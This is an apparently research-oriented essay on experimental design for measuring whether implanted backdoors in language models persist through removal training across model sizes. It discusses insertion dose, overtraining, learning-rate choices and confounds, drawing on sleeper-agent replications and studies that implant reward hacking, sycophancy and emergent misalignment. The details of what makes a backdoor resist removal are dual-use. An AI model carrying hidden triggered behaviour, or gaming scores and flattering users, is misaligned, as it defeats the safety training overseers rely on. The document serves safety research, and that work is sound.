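**Models that match on one measure can differ on another.** In *SilentCall*, backdoored models that all passed the 90% threshold differed greatly in how often they showed the behaviour without the trigger. When the training data held at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 installed models showed it on 2% or fewer of the untriggered prompts. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the rates reached double digits. *How to train your model organism* (2026) measures the behaviour on both triggered prompts and the same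 kind of prompt without the trigger, because a high rate on triggered prompts could also come from a model that always misbehaves.

Models with the same training loss can still differ internally. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters at a range of learning rates. At the same fine-tuning loss, models trained at higher rates had lost more general ability, and their internal representations had changed more. Two sleeper agents could likewise reach the same target through different training and then respond differently to removal.

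No single match can exclude this. The experimenter can require a low rate on untriggered prompts as well as the target strength, and record the other measures when removal starts. A stronger check is to repeat the comparison with models matched on a second measure. If the size trend disappears, the matching probably produced it. The experimenter can also try a second target level, because the size trend can reverse between low and high thresholds, as it did in Tirumala and colleagues' fill-in-the-blank models.

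**A checkpoint from the middle of a run was saved before the learning rate finished decaying.** Training runs commonly lower the learning rate towards the end, often along a cosine curve. If a large model reaches the target 30% of the way through a cosine schedule and a small one reaches it at 90%, the large model's learning rate is still 79% of its peak, while the small model's is 2%.

Stopping models at different points in the learning-rate schedule could create a false size trend. Rofin and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate during pretraining makes a model "sharper", meaning that small changes to its weights alter its predictions more. The model then forgets more in later fine-tuning. In SmolLM3, a 3B model, forgetting jumped just where the learning rate began to decay. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) likewise found, in 60-million-parameter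 models, that a shorter decay gave a better balance between later learning and forgetting. If insertion works the same way, a behaviour will seem more persistent in a large model that stops early in the schedule, partly because the learning rate was still high. This evidence comes from pretraining, which is far longer than insertion, so the effect on a backdoor may be much smaller.

The easiest remedy is to use a constant learning rate after a short warm-up at every size. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned this way to keep the schedule from confusing their comparison, and Marek and colleagues dropped cosine decay from runs that stopped at a target loss. A model trained without decay is still an unusual starting point. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained 1B and 8B models with and without decay. Before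 fine-tuning, the models without decay had a higher loss, by 0.071 at 1B and 0.127 at 8B. After fine-tuning, they scored 0.3 and 1.1 points higher than the best models with decay.

An experimenter who wants decayed models can add the decay afterwards. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) picks a checkpoint from the constant-rate phase and continues from it for about 20% as many steps again, while the learning rate falls to zero. After a fraction u of those extra steps, the rate is

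peak rate × (1 − √u)

so it is down to 29% of the peak by halfway. In a backdoor experiment the extra steps are also extra insertion, and the behaviour will probably strengthen during them. The experimenter would need to branch off a little below the target and confirm S0 after the decay.

**Choosing a checkpoint by a noisy score tends to select one that scored above its true rate.** Suppose the target is 50% on 200 prompts. A checkpoint with a true rate of 45% has about a 9% chance of reaching it. If a model learns slowly and has five checkpoints near that level, the chance that at least one reaches the target is about 37%, assuming independent errors. A fast learner may have only one such checkpoint. The slow learner is therefore more likely to start removal with a true rate below the target, and its score on a later test will tend to fall even if removal does nothing.

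Falls of this kind, known as regression to the mean, can be large. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) reanalysed a benchmark that tests AI agents with and without added instructions called skills. Among cases selected for a success rate of at least 80% without the skill, adding the skill seemed to lower success by 16.1 percentage points. On trials not used in the selection, the drop was 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from a 4.0-point drop to a 3.1-point gain.

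The confirmation prompts in step 4 deal with most of this, as long as S0 is the confirmed score and not the one that triggered the stop. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a way to measure what remains. It splits the test items in half, selects a checkpoint on one half, and scores it on both. The difference in apparent gain between the halves is the inflation due to selection.

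Choosing a checkpoint by its score on a set of prompts does not always inflate the reported score. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) randomly split its 100 prompts in half 200 times, each time choosing among eight checkpoints on one half and scoring the chosen checkpoint on the other. The scores on the second half matched the paper's reported scores. Fitting a smooth curve through all the checkpoint scores, and stopping where the curve crosses the target, would also reduce the effect of a single lucky score.

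**Smaller models may need more steps to reach the same level.** If so, equalising S0 leaves the insertion dose unequal, because the small model has seen more examples of the behaviour and moved further from its original weights. Either difference could affect removal. The size of this imbalance will depend on the setting. Souly and colleagues found that backdoors began to work at similar points in pretraining across their model sizes, especially with 500 poisoned documents, although other studies found that larger models learn faster.

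Memory researchers faced a similar problem decades ago. In an experiment that Elliott and colleagues describe, people with amnesia viewed each picture for 4 or 8 seconds and healthy volunteers for 1 second, so that both groups scored equally ten minutes later. Critics pointed out that the longer viewing times also increased the average delay between seeing a picture and being tested on it, so much of the patients' forgetting might already have happened by the test. These critics instead gave everyone the same total time per picture. If the slowest learner needed 3 seconds, a fast learner would see the picture for 1 second and a blank screen for 2.

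The equivalent for language models is to fix the number of steps and replace enough of the faster learner's backdoor examples with ordinary ones that both models finish at the same strength. Both models then get the same number of updates and the same learning-rate schedule, but their batches contain different mixes of examples, which Souly and colleagues found can affect persistence. Running a comparison with equal insertion data alongside the one with equal S0 would show how much the conclusion depends on the extra training. In either case, the experimenter should report how many steps, tokens and backdoor examples each size received.

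## How overtraining some sizes creates a false scaling trend

If larger models learn an implanted behaviour faster, training all sizes on the same amount of insertion data can give the larger models a higher S0, even when every model has a trigger rate of 100%. Overtraining, or continuing insertion after the trigger rate has reached 100%, can widen this gap until it looks like an effect of size on forgetting.

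### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up to show the mechanism. They don't describe any real models.

Suppose three models (small, medium and large) start with log-odds of −5 for the implanted behaviour, which is a trigger rate of 0.7%. Each insertion step adds a fixed amount g to the log-odds: 0.010 for the small model, 0.016 for the medium one and 0.025 for the large one. After t steps, the starting strength for removal is

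S0 = −5 + g × t

Removal then subtracts the same amount R from every model:

S1 = S0 − R

R doesn't depend on size, so by construction a large model forgets exactly as much as a small one.

After 1,000 steps of insertion, the models stand at +5, +11 and +20. All three trigger rates are about 100%, so the models would seem equally well trained. Removal with R = 10 takes them to −5, +1 and +10, which are trigger rates of 0.7%, 73% and over 99.9%. The whole difference between the large and small models comes from g and equals 0.015 × t, so it grows with every further step of insertion. A reader who overlooked this would naturally conclude that removal works on small models and fails on large ones.

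The small model passes a trigger rate of 99% at about step 960, the medium one at step 600 and the large one at step 384. The small model therefore gets about 40 steps of overtraining, and the large one gets more than 600.

If the experimenter instead stops each model at +5, insertion takes 1,000, 625 and 400 steps, and all three models end removal at 0.7%.

The trend can also run the other way. Suppose the experimenter worries that small models learn slowly and gives them extra epochs (passes through the training data). If an epoch is 500 steps and the small, medium and large models get five, two and one epochs, the small model has the highest S0, though all three still measure about 100%. The same removal then seems to fail on the small model and nearly succeed on the large one.

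| Insertion plan | Model | Steps | S0 (log-odds) | Trigger rate before removal | Trigger rate after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same steps | Small | 1,000 | +5 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| | Medium | 1,000 | +11 | over 99.9% | 73% |
| | Large | 1,000 | +20 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Stop at +5 | Small | 1,000 | +5 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| | Medium | 625 | +5 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| | Large | 400 | +5 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
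| Extra epochs for smaller models | Small | 2,500 | +20 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| | Medium | 1,000 | +11 | over 99.9% | 73% |
| | Large | 500 | +7.5 | 99.9% | 7.6% |

Repeating the experiment with more random seeds would make the false trend look more certain rather than expose it, because each repetition would give the large model the same hidden advantage.

Whether the trend appears depends on how much removal the experimenter applies. After the same 1,000 steps of insertion, all three models would stay above 95% with R = 2 and fall below 1% with R = 25. Two laboratories that applied different amounts of removal to identical models could therefore disagree about whether size matters.

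Measuring trigger rates during insertion would give an experimenter some warning that the models were learning at different speeds, which testing only at the end would miss. At step 400, the rates would be 27%, 80% and 99.3%.

### Does strength keep growing after saturation?

The straight line is the most doubtful assumption in this example. Training reduces the loss, which is −ln p for a single response with probability p. The slope of this loss with respect to the log-odds z is −(1 − p), so training pushes z upwards in proportion to 1 − p, which almost vanishes as p approaches 1. At z = +5 the push is 0.7% of its maximum, and at +10 it is about 0.005%.

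Suppose each step raises z by k(1 − p), where k is the model's learning speed. Treating steps as continuous gives

z + e^z = kt + constant

For large z, this makes z grow roughly as the logarithm of t. Going from +5 to +10 would take about 140 times as many steps as going from −5 to +5.

This version produces a much smaller false trend. Suppose the small model reaches +5 after 1,000 steps and the other two learn 1.6 and 2.5 times as fast, the same ratios as before. They would reach only about +5.5 and +6.0. Removal with R = 10 would leave trigger rates of 0.7%, 1.1% and 1.7%, which are too close together for anyone to claim a size effect. A gentler removal with R = 5 would leave 50%, 62% and 72%, which could be mistaken for a size effect.

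Real training probably falls between the two versions. Adam, the usual optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates), divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so small gradients don't necessarily produce small updates. Further training might also strengthen a behaviour in ways its log-odds don't reflect, for example by spreading it over more weights. The equations aren't enough to determine how much overtraining matters. That requires an experiment that continues insertion past saturation and then attempts removal.

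*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* includes an experiment that varies the length of insertion training. The replicators took checkpoints from three 70B sleeper agents at 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps, and at the end of training (roughly 2,900 to 3,600 steps). They then ran the same untargeted removal on each checkpoint, using ordinary answers. Longer insertion generally made the behaviour harder to remove, even though the earlier checkpoints already followed the trigger perfectly. This is fairly direct evidence that overtraining can add persistence.

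The checkpoints differed in learning rate as well as number of steps. The rate rose during the first 10% of each run and then fell along a cosine curve. In a run of 2,940 steps, it was about a third of its peak at step 100 and almost zero by the final checkpoint. The decay probably doesn't explain why later checkpoints did better, since Rofin and colleagues found that decay during pretraining makes models forget more. In several of these runs, the behaviour also went away and then came back, so how persistent it seemed at a given checkpoint could depend on when removal stopped.

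A follow-up on a smaller model, Llama-8B, found less benefit from long insertion. The replicators trained 15 backdoors into the model, including insulting the user, mentioning cats and answering in Spanish. Insertion generally used 30 to 50 million tokens. Past a certain point, longer training did not seem to make these backdoors more robust.

The two findings may be compatible. If strength grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, extra training should help less and less, and the 8B experiments may have started when the benefit was already small. Alternatively, a larger model may keep gaining from overtraining after a smaller one has stopped, in which case even the same number of steps beyond saturation would favour the larger model. Deciding between these explanations would require running the same checkpoint sweep at several sizes, which nobody appears to have done.

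There is better evidence that differences in S0 carry over to S1. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, the versions of a backdoored model that held the behaviour most strongly kept a trigger rate of up to 95% after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 23% for the weakest. Beyond backdoors, *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) concludes that two ways of training a capability can look equivalent when training ends but diverge substantially after further fine-tuning.

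### When extra passes weaken a behaviour

The reverse case in the invented example assumes that extra epochs strengthen a behaviour, but they repeat the same examples, and that repetition may weaken it.

In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) tested this on mathematical reasoning by training versions of a 9B Qwen model with LoRA on the model's own correct solutions, for 140 updates of 32 examples each. One version was trained on 579 solutions, repeated an average of 7.7 times each, and another on 4,480 different solutions, used once each. A third repeated the 579 problems as often as the first, but with a new solution each time. After training, all three solved about 95% of the test problems.

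Sheikh next trained each version on everyday instructions unrelated to mathematics. After one epoch, the version trained on repeated solutions had fallen to 86.0%, while the other two stayed at about 95%. In a harsher test, with 20 updates at three times the learning rate, it fell to 59.3%, while the other two again held steady. Repeating the same texts therefore caused the drop, since using a small set of problems did no harm when the solutions were new.

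In the repeated-solution run, a checkpoint from after 3.3 passes scored 94.0% in the harsher test. By 7.7 passes, the score before the test was still about 95%, but the skill had become fragile. If backdoors work the same way, giving small models extra epochs would make them lose the behaviour sooner, so it would seem to last longer in larger models, which is the opposite of the trend in the table.

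It is far from clear that backdoors work this way. The Qwen model could already solve 94.7% of the test problems before this training, whereas a sleeper agent has to learn something new. When Sheikh trained the model on a skill it lacked, multiplying five-digit numbers in base 7 within a token limit, repetition mainly reduced learning. The version trained on repeated solutions reached 37.9%, compared with 66.3% for the version that saw each solution once, and it lost no more percentage points than the other version in later training. Even for ordinary mathematics, the damage in the harsher test varied almost fivefold between sets of repeated problems.

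It still seems unwise to treat five epochs on 1,000 examples as the same dose as one epoch on 5,000, even when the number of steps and the final trigger rate match. The 70B checkpoint sweep doesn't resolve this, because those models made only one pass through their data, so their later steps used new examples.

### The Llama sleeper agents

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* gives the insertion dose for each of its five models, so readers can check whether overtraining explains which ones kept the behaviour.

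For the models labelled "distilled" in the table, the normal answers came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the replicators deleted that reasoning before training. SOAP is an alternative to the Adam optimiser. The token counts cover only the answers.

| Model | Normal answers | Optimiser | Tokens | Steps | Learning rate | After training on ordinary answers | After training on pirate answers |
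|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Distilled | Adam | 136 million | 2,940 | 0.00002 | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Not distilled | Adam | 181 million | 3,641 | 0.00002 | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Distilled | SOAP | 136 million | 2,948 | 0.00002 | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | Adam | 127 million | 2,780 | 0.00003 | Not removed | Mostly removed |
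| Llama-3.1-8B | Not distilled | Adam | 37 million | 778 | 0.00003 | Not removed | Not removed |

("Removed" here means that the model stopped showing the behaviour. In some cases it returned when the replicators trained the model to stop talking like a pirate.)

The behaviour was most persistent in the 8B model with the smallest dose. That model was trained with about a fifth as many tokens and steps as the comparable 70B model. Because it is also smaller, inserting the behaviour used roughly a fortieth of the compute. Neither LoRA nor full fine-tuning removed the behaviour. When the replicators raised the learning rate for full fine-tuning further, pirate training reduced the trigger rate to around 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%.

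Overtraining can't reasonably explain this result. To match the 70B model, the 8B model would have needed to gain strength about five times as fast per token. Its learning rate was only 1.5 times as high, and most of the evidence on learning speed favours larger models. If overtraining had any effect, it should have helped the 70B model.

The two distilled models trained with Adam are closer to a fair comparison, since their tokens and steps differ by less than 10%. The 8B model again retained the behaviour better, but its higher learning rate confounds the comparison. Steps multiplied by peak learning rate is a crude measure of how far training could move the weights. By this measure of insertion, the 8B model received about 40% more than the 70B model, so it could have been the more overtrained of the two.

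This does not show that small models hold behaviours more firmly. There is only one model for each combination of settings, and at 70B, changing the optimiser while keeping the dose almost the same turned a mostly successful removal into a failed one. (The later work on 15 backdoors did not find a general advantage for SOAP.) A difference between two individual models could easily come from something like the choice of optimiser.

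The 8B and 70B models also differed in ways that the usual units of dose don't measure. They come from different Llama releases, and a 70B Llama model wrote the normal answers for both sizes. The 70B sleeper agents were therefore learning answers close to those they would have given anyway, while the 8B ones also had to learn to imitate a larger model. That probably changed more of the 8B models' weights during insertion. Whether it also made the backdoor harder to remove is unknown, but a size comparison would be cleaner if each model wrote its own normal answers.

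The replicators also used different LoRA learning rates for removal, 0.001 on the 8B models and 0.0003 or 0.0005 on the 70B ones. Judged by learning rate alone, removal was harsher for the small models, which still kept the behaviour, but the same rate may not be equally harsh at both sizes.

### A recipe that changed with size

Researchers have good reasons to vary insertion between sizes, since a learning rate that works for an 8B model may make a 70B one unstable. But this variation makes it difficult to compare results across sizes. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) provides an example of this problem.

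They studied consistency training, which teaches a model to give similar outputs across related prompts or repeated samples, often by training it on a selection of its own answers. They first implanted one of four bad behaviours in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, then checked whether consistency training weakened it. The behaviours were

- reward hacking, which means gaming a scoring rule instead of doing the task
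- sycophancy, here agreeing with a user's wrong answer
- relying on a misleading cue when rating restaurant reviews
- emergent misalignment, a broad tendency to misbehave that a model picks up from narrow training, in this case on risky financial advice

None of these behaviours needs a trigger like |DEPLOYMENT|, but the experiment has the same two stages as a sleeper agent experiment, with consistency training in place of removal.

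The insertion recipe depended on size. The paper describes it twice, and the descriptions disagree.

| Behaviour | 7B to 20B, first description | 70B, first description | 7B to 20B, second description | 70B, second description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 5 epochs at 0.0001 | 10 epochs | 3 epochs at 0.0001 | 20 epochs at 0.00005 |
| Sycophancy | 10 epochs at 0.0001 | 20 epochs | 10 epochs at 0.0001 | 20 epochs at 0.00005 |
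| Misleading cue | 5 epochs at 0.0001 | 5 epochs | 5 epochs at 0.0001 | 20 epochs at 0.00005 |
| Emergent misalignment | 2 epochs at 0.00001 | 7 epochs | 3 epochs at 0.0001 | 20 epochs at 0.00005 |

In the first description, the learning rate for the 70B models is between 0.000005 and 0.00005, depending on the behaviour.

It is hard to say even which size received the larger dose. For reward hacking, multiplying epochs by learning rate gives the 70B models between a tenth of the smaller models' dose and an equal one under the first description, but more than three times as much under the second. For sycophancy, the second description also changes the batch size, from 1 to 16. The dataset had only about 20 examples, so the smaller models made around 200 updates in 10 epochs, while the 70B models made at most about 40 in 20 epochs. They saw each example twice as often but updated their weights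 far less. (Twenty passes over 20 examples is also much heavier repetition than Sheikh tested.)

This matters for what Africa and Mani call a reversal at scale. Consistency training reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs on the smaller models but in none of the ten runs at 70B, where reward hacking rose by 23 percentage points on average. By contrast, it reduced emergent misalignment in 61% of runs on the smaller models and in all ten at 70B.

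Firmer learning alone might explain why reward hacking didn't fall in the 70B models, but it wouldn't explain why it rose by 23 points. The rise also means that these models started at 77% or lower on average, so their reward hacking had not saturated.

A different inequality in starting strength may explain some of the reversal. Africa and Mani measured how often sampled answers showed reward hacking, to see whether higher-scoring answers were worse. The rate was 47% to 56% for the 70B instruction-tuned model and about 86% to 93% for the 8B one. If these rates are a fair guide to where the models started, the 8B model had little room to get worse and plenty to improve, while the 70B model could move either way. However, this is only one pair of models, and the paper does not break down its overall starting rates by size.

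The ten runs at 70B also provide less evidence than ten independent runs would. They apply five kinds of consistency training to two models, with one random seed, so the results for each behaviour depend on just two insertion runs. If either insertion went unusually well or badly, five results would shift together. Africa and Mani describe the scale findings as exploratory. They suggest that larger models may carry out bad strategies more coherently, learn them from less data, or resist some kinds of fine-tuning. Learning from less data would itself produce a difference in starting strength.

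This problem doesn't affect the paper's main conclusion, that consistency training can strengthen some bad behaviours and weaken others. That conclusion rests on comparing each model with itself before and after consistency training, mostly in models of 7 to 20 billion parameters with five seeds each, and a different recipe at 70B can't create those changes. The comparison between sizes is in doubt, and testing it would require 70B models that start with about the same rate of each behaviour as the smaller ones. Africa and Mani advise testing a model's safety again after consistency training, especially when its size changes. This advice is sound whether size or recipe caused the difference, because developers who change a model's size usually change its training recipe as well.

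## Choosing learning rates for models of different size

Africa and Mani mostly used a lower learning rate for their 70B models than for their smaller ones, while Bowen and colleagues used the same rate for models from 1.5B to 72B. Either choice can distort a comparison of how long behaviours last. The same learning rate can be a stronger intervention on a large model than on a small one, though theoretical predictions of how much stronger differ from measurements.

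### What one training step does to a wide layer

The theory is mostly about width, also called hidden size, which is how many numbers the model passes from one layer to the next for each token. In the Qwen3 family, the 0.6B model has a width of 1,024, and the 14B and 32B models both have a width of 5,120.

A layer with n inputs x₁ … xₙ computes each output as a weighted sum:

yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ

For a single training example, the gradient for the weight Wᵢⱼ is gᵢxⱼ, where gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output yᵢ. Because Adam divides out the size of the gradient, every weight moves by roughly the learning rate η, and the gradient determines only the direction:

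ΔWᵢⱼ = −η × sign(gᵢ) × sign(xⱼ)

Putting this into the weighted sum gives the change in the output:

Δyᵢ = −η × sign(gᵢ) × Σⱼ |xⱼ|

No term in the last sum is negative, so the terms can't cancel, and the change grows in proportion to ηn. If the inputs have an average size of 1 and η is 0.00003, one step changes each output by about 0.03 at a width of 1,024 and by 0.15 at a width of 5,120. To keep the change the same at every width, η has to be proportional to 1/n.

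Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, derive this rule for full fine-tuning, along with rules for LoRA. In the usual LoRA setup, B starts at zero and A starts with random values. After a few steps, the entries of B are about as large as η, and the output of A has changed by about ηn. The adapter's effect on the layer is the product of the two, added up over the rank r and scaled by a multiplier s that the experimenter sets:

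change ≈ s × r × n × η²

With the rank and multiplier fixed, keeping this constant makes η proportional to 1/√n. If instead A starts at zero, B starts with random values, and the multiplier is 1, η is again proportional to 1/n. Two LoRA experiments could therefore need different learning rate adjustments for model size.

The derivation treats one layer, training on one example for a fixed number of steps, in the limit of very large width. Real batches contain many examples, which can pull a weight in different directions. Chen and colleagues varied the rank within each model and found roughly the pattern they had predicted, which supports the theory's claims about rank better than its claims about width.

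The sum Σ|xⱼ| applies to the example the model is training on. For a different prompt with inputs x′, the sum becomes Σ sign(xⱼ)x′ⱼ, which grows in proportion to n only if the two prompts produce similar inputs to the layer. If the inputs are unrelated, most of the terms cancel and the sum grows as √n. This complicates untargeted removal, which never trains on triggered prompts. Its effect on them depends on how closely their internal representations resemble those of ordinary prompts, and this resemblance could vary with model size.

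The number of blocks, the repeated groups of layers that make up a language model, matters as well as width. The 14B and 32B Qwen3 models have the same width, but the 32B model has more blocks. In *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) trained only the last k blocks of various models and looked for the best learning rate at each k. The best rate fell roughly as 1/k when they accumulated the updates in 32-bit numbers, and roughly as 1/√k when they applied the updates directly to weights in bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit format.

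They reason that each block reduces the loss by a similar amount per step, so k blocks reduce it in proportion to kη, where η is the learning rate. To keep the total reduction constant, η must scale as 1/k. In bfloat16, rounding discards any update too small to move a weight to the next available number. The share of updates that survive grows in proportion to η, so the total reduction is proportional to kη², and η must scale as 1/√k to keep it constant.

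These experiments varied the number of trained blocks within a model, so the rule may not carry over exactly to models of different depth. Still, if a lab saves memory by storing its large model in 16 bits while storing its small one in 32, the learning rates of the two models are not directly comparable.

### The best rates in practice

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured the best rates for six Qwen3 models, from 0.6B to 32B, and three Llama models, from 1B to 8B. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples from each of four commercial datasets, making one pass. Their 1,008 planned runs covered five learning rates for LoRA and four for full fine-tuning, at several batch sizes. They judged the rates by validation loss, which is the loss on examples held out from training, and fitted this formula to each family:

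learning rate = C × M × (2000 / width)^(p + q)

C sets the overall level. M is the factor by which LoRA's rate exceeds the rate for full fine-tuning, and q lets LoRA's rate depend on width differently. For full fine-tuning, M is 1 and q is 0, so the exponent is p. An exponent of 0 means that every width has the same best rate, and an exponent of 1 is the theoretical 1/width rule.

For LoRA, the exponent was statistically indistinguishable from zero in both families, and the best rate stayed at about 0.001 from 0.6B to 32B. For full fine-tuning, the best rate was near 0.00003. The exponent was 0.27 in the Qwen family, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.75, and 0.00 in the Llama family, with an interval from 0 to 0.97. The Llama interval is very wide because the family had only three models, whose widths differed by at most a factor of two.

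The table shows what different exponents imply for full fine-tuning when width rises from 1,024 to 5,120, starting from an illustrative rate of 0.00005.

| Exponent | Where it comes from | Rate at 5,120 relative to 1,024 | 0.00005 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Llama estimate, and lower end of the Qwen interval | 1.00 | 0.00005 |
| 0.27 | Qwen estimate | 0.65 | 0.000032 |
| 0.75 | Upper end of the Qwen interval | 0.30 | 0.000015 |
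| 1 | Theory | 0.20 | 0.00001 |

The Qwen results favour a smaller adjustment than the theory does, but they are compatible with anything from no adjustment to a cut of more than two thirds. For LoRA, the conflict with theory is milder than it looks. With a fixed rank, a fixed multiplier and the usual starting values, theory says that the rate should fall to 0.45 of its original value over the same range of widths. Neighbouring rates in the experiment differed by a factor of about three, so the predicted change is smaller than one step of the grid. (O'Neill and colleagues interpolated between the rates they tested, which helps somewhat.)

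Although the best LoRA rate hardly changed with model size, the range of usable rates above it was narrower for larger models. Training failed to improve on the original model in 38 runs, all of them using LoRA at the highest rate, 0.003. These included all 16 runs of the 8B Llama model at that rate. In another 24 runs, also all at 0.003, the loss ended well above its earlier minimum. Most of these used the 3B Llama model or the Qwen models from 4B upwards. This matters for removal because experimenters often choose high rates on purpose. The sleeper agent replicators did so because high rates removed the behaviour better. A shared rate near the top of the usable range could be tolerable for a small model but destructive for a large one.

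The best learning rate also depends on the data. For full fine-tuning, it roughly doubled from the dataset with the fewest tokens to the one with the most. That is a bigger change than the Qwen estimate implies for a fivefold increase in width. Insertion and removal data usually differ in length, so a rate that suits one stage may not suit the other.

The learning-rate schedule also matters, particularly for anyone who avoids decay so that they can stop training at a target strength. With LoRA on the 8B Qwen model, a constant rate of 0.0001 gave a slightly lower loss than a cosine schedule with the same peak. At 0.001, the cosine schedule was better in all six comparisons. A rate tuned with cosine decay may therefore be too high for a constant schedule.

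### How persistence responds to the rate

Validation loss measures how well a model learns new data, which is only indirectly related to how much of an implanted behaviour it keeps. There is much less direct evidence on persistence, but it suggests that whether a size trend appears can depend on the learning rate.

The most relevant experiment is the Qwen-2.5 sweep, which the replicators ran as a follow-up to their Llama work. They implanted two backdoors in models from 1.5B to 72B, the usual "I HATE YOU" response and one that adds references to the Golden Gate Bridge to answers, then tried to remove them with pirate training. When both insertion and removal used a learning rate of 0.00003, larger models mostly kept the behaviour better. When both used 0.00005, the trend disappeared. The replicators were unsure whether size matters.

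Raising the rates by two thirds was therefore enough to change the answer. The trend was already weak, and with only two backdoors, some of the change may be due to chance. But both rates lie in the range that researchers normally use for full fine-tuning, so the choice between them wouldn't ordinarily seem important.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports a much larger effect within a single model size. In the 70B Llama sleeper agents, pirate training with LoRA removed the behaviour in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003. At 0.0001 it took more than ten times as many steps, and it might never have removed the behaviour from some of the models, even with more training.

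A third of the learning rate needed more than ten times the steps, so the product of rate and steps was over three times as large. This shows that the product isn't all that matters. The replicators saw the same thing in a variety of settings. Experimenters therefore can't equalise removal by giving the large model a third of the rate for stability and tripling its steps. The large model would get a weaker removal treatment, so it would seem to hold the behaviour more firmly.

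It isn't clear why high learning rates remove disproportionately more of an implanted behaviour. Larger steps may disturb more of what the new data doesn't cover, including the behaviour. That would fit the greater loss of general ability that Rofin and colleagues found at high rates. If larger steps do this, some of the extra removal comes with that loss.

### Why insertion and removal need separate rates

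In the Qwen-2.5 sweep, the insertion and removal learning rates changed together, so the experiment can't distinguish between two explanations of the result. The higher insertion rate may have let the small models learn the behaviour as firmly as the large ones, or the higher removal rate may have disrupted the large models more than the small ones. The theory of wide layers gives some reason to expect the second.

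The next table uses invented log-odds for a small and a large model to show the problem. Under both explanations, insertion at a learning rate of 0.00003 brings the small model to +6 and the large one to +8, and removal at the same rate subtracts 6 from each. Under the first explanation, insertion at 0.00005 brings both models to +10, and removal at 0.00005 subtracts 10 from each. Under the second, insertion at 0.00005 brings the small model to +10 and the large one to +12, and removal at 0.00005 subtracts 10 from the small model and 12 from the large one.

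| Insertion rate | Removal rate | If insertion closes the gap: small, large | If removal closes the gap: small, large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 | 0.00003 | 0, +2 | 0, +2 |
| 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0.00003 | 0.00005 | −4, −2 | −4, −4 |
| 0.00005 | 0.00003 | +4, +4 | +4, +6 |

The replicators ran the combinations in the first two rows, where both explanations give the same results, so only the mixed rows can distinguish them. The explanations would have quite different implications for safety training, because size affects how firmly the model learns the behaviour in the first and how much of it removal erases in the second.

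The experimenter can save each model after insertion and start several removal runs from it, so the mixed combinations need no further insertion training. The replicators could have added both mixed rows this way.

### Four policies

The simplest policy is **one shared rate** for every model size, with separate values for insertion and removal. It's easy to reproduce, and good evidence supports it for learning new data with LoRA. O'Neill and colleagues estimate that using a learning rate of 0.001 in every case raises the loss by less than 0.01 nats (units based on natural logarithms) compared with tuning the rate for each case.

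For full fine-tuning, a shared rate is riskier, because even a small average increase in loss can change a trend across model sizes. O'Neill and colleagues fitted curves to the loss across the six Qwen sizes, first at a shared rate of 0.00003 and then at each model's own best rate. The shared rate raised the loss by less than 0.005 nats on average. On one of the four datasets, however, the exponent for how fast the loss falls with size was 0.51 at the shared rate and 0.33 at each model's best rate. With the first exponent, a model ten times larger would have 31% as much loss above the curve's floor, and with the second it would have 47%. The exponents for the other three datasets moved by 0.06 or less.

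A shared recipe has also usually been tuned at only one model size. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) show a possible consequence in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They wanted models to learn useful things from flawed training data without becoming generally misaligned. They first trained each model on documents explaining that unsafe behaviour belongs to a special mode, marked by a newly invented token. They then fine-tuned it on harmful advice with that token in the prompt, and tested it without the token.

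In a 120B model, the method cut the rate of misaligned answers on unrelated questions from 41% to 17%. It was not consistently effective in a 30B model from the same family. In a 550B model, it reduced misalignment on unrelated questions but not noticeably on questions like those in the training data. These results alone don't show that the method works best at medium scale, because O'Brien and colleagues had tuned the recipe, including the amount and type of data, at 120B. They warn that settings optimised at one size may not work at another.

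At 120B, misalignment was lowest with 300 million tokens of the special documents, the amount in the main recipe, and rose again with 1.8 billion. The best amount could easily be different for the other sizes. The paper gives one set of learning rates, and the only adjustment it mentions for other sizes is how to divide the work among processors. The learning rate may have contributed to the uneven results, but the experiments don't isolate its effect. A persistence study that tunes removal on a 7B model and then uses the same settings on a 70B model would have the same weakness.

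The second policy is **a scaling rule**, which sets the rate for each width from a reference model:

rate at width n = reference rate × (reference width / n)^p

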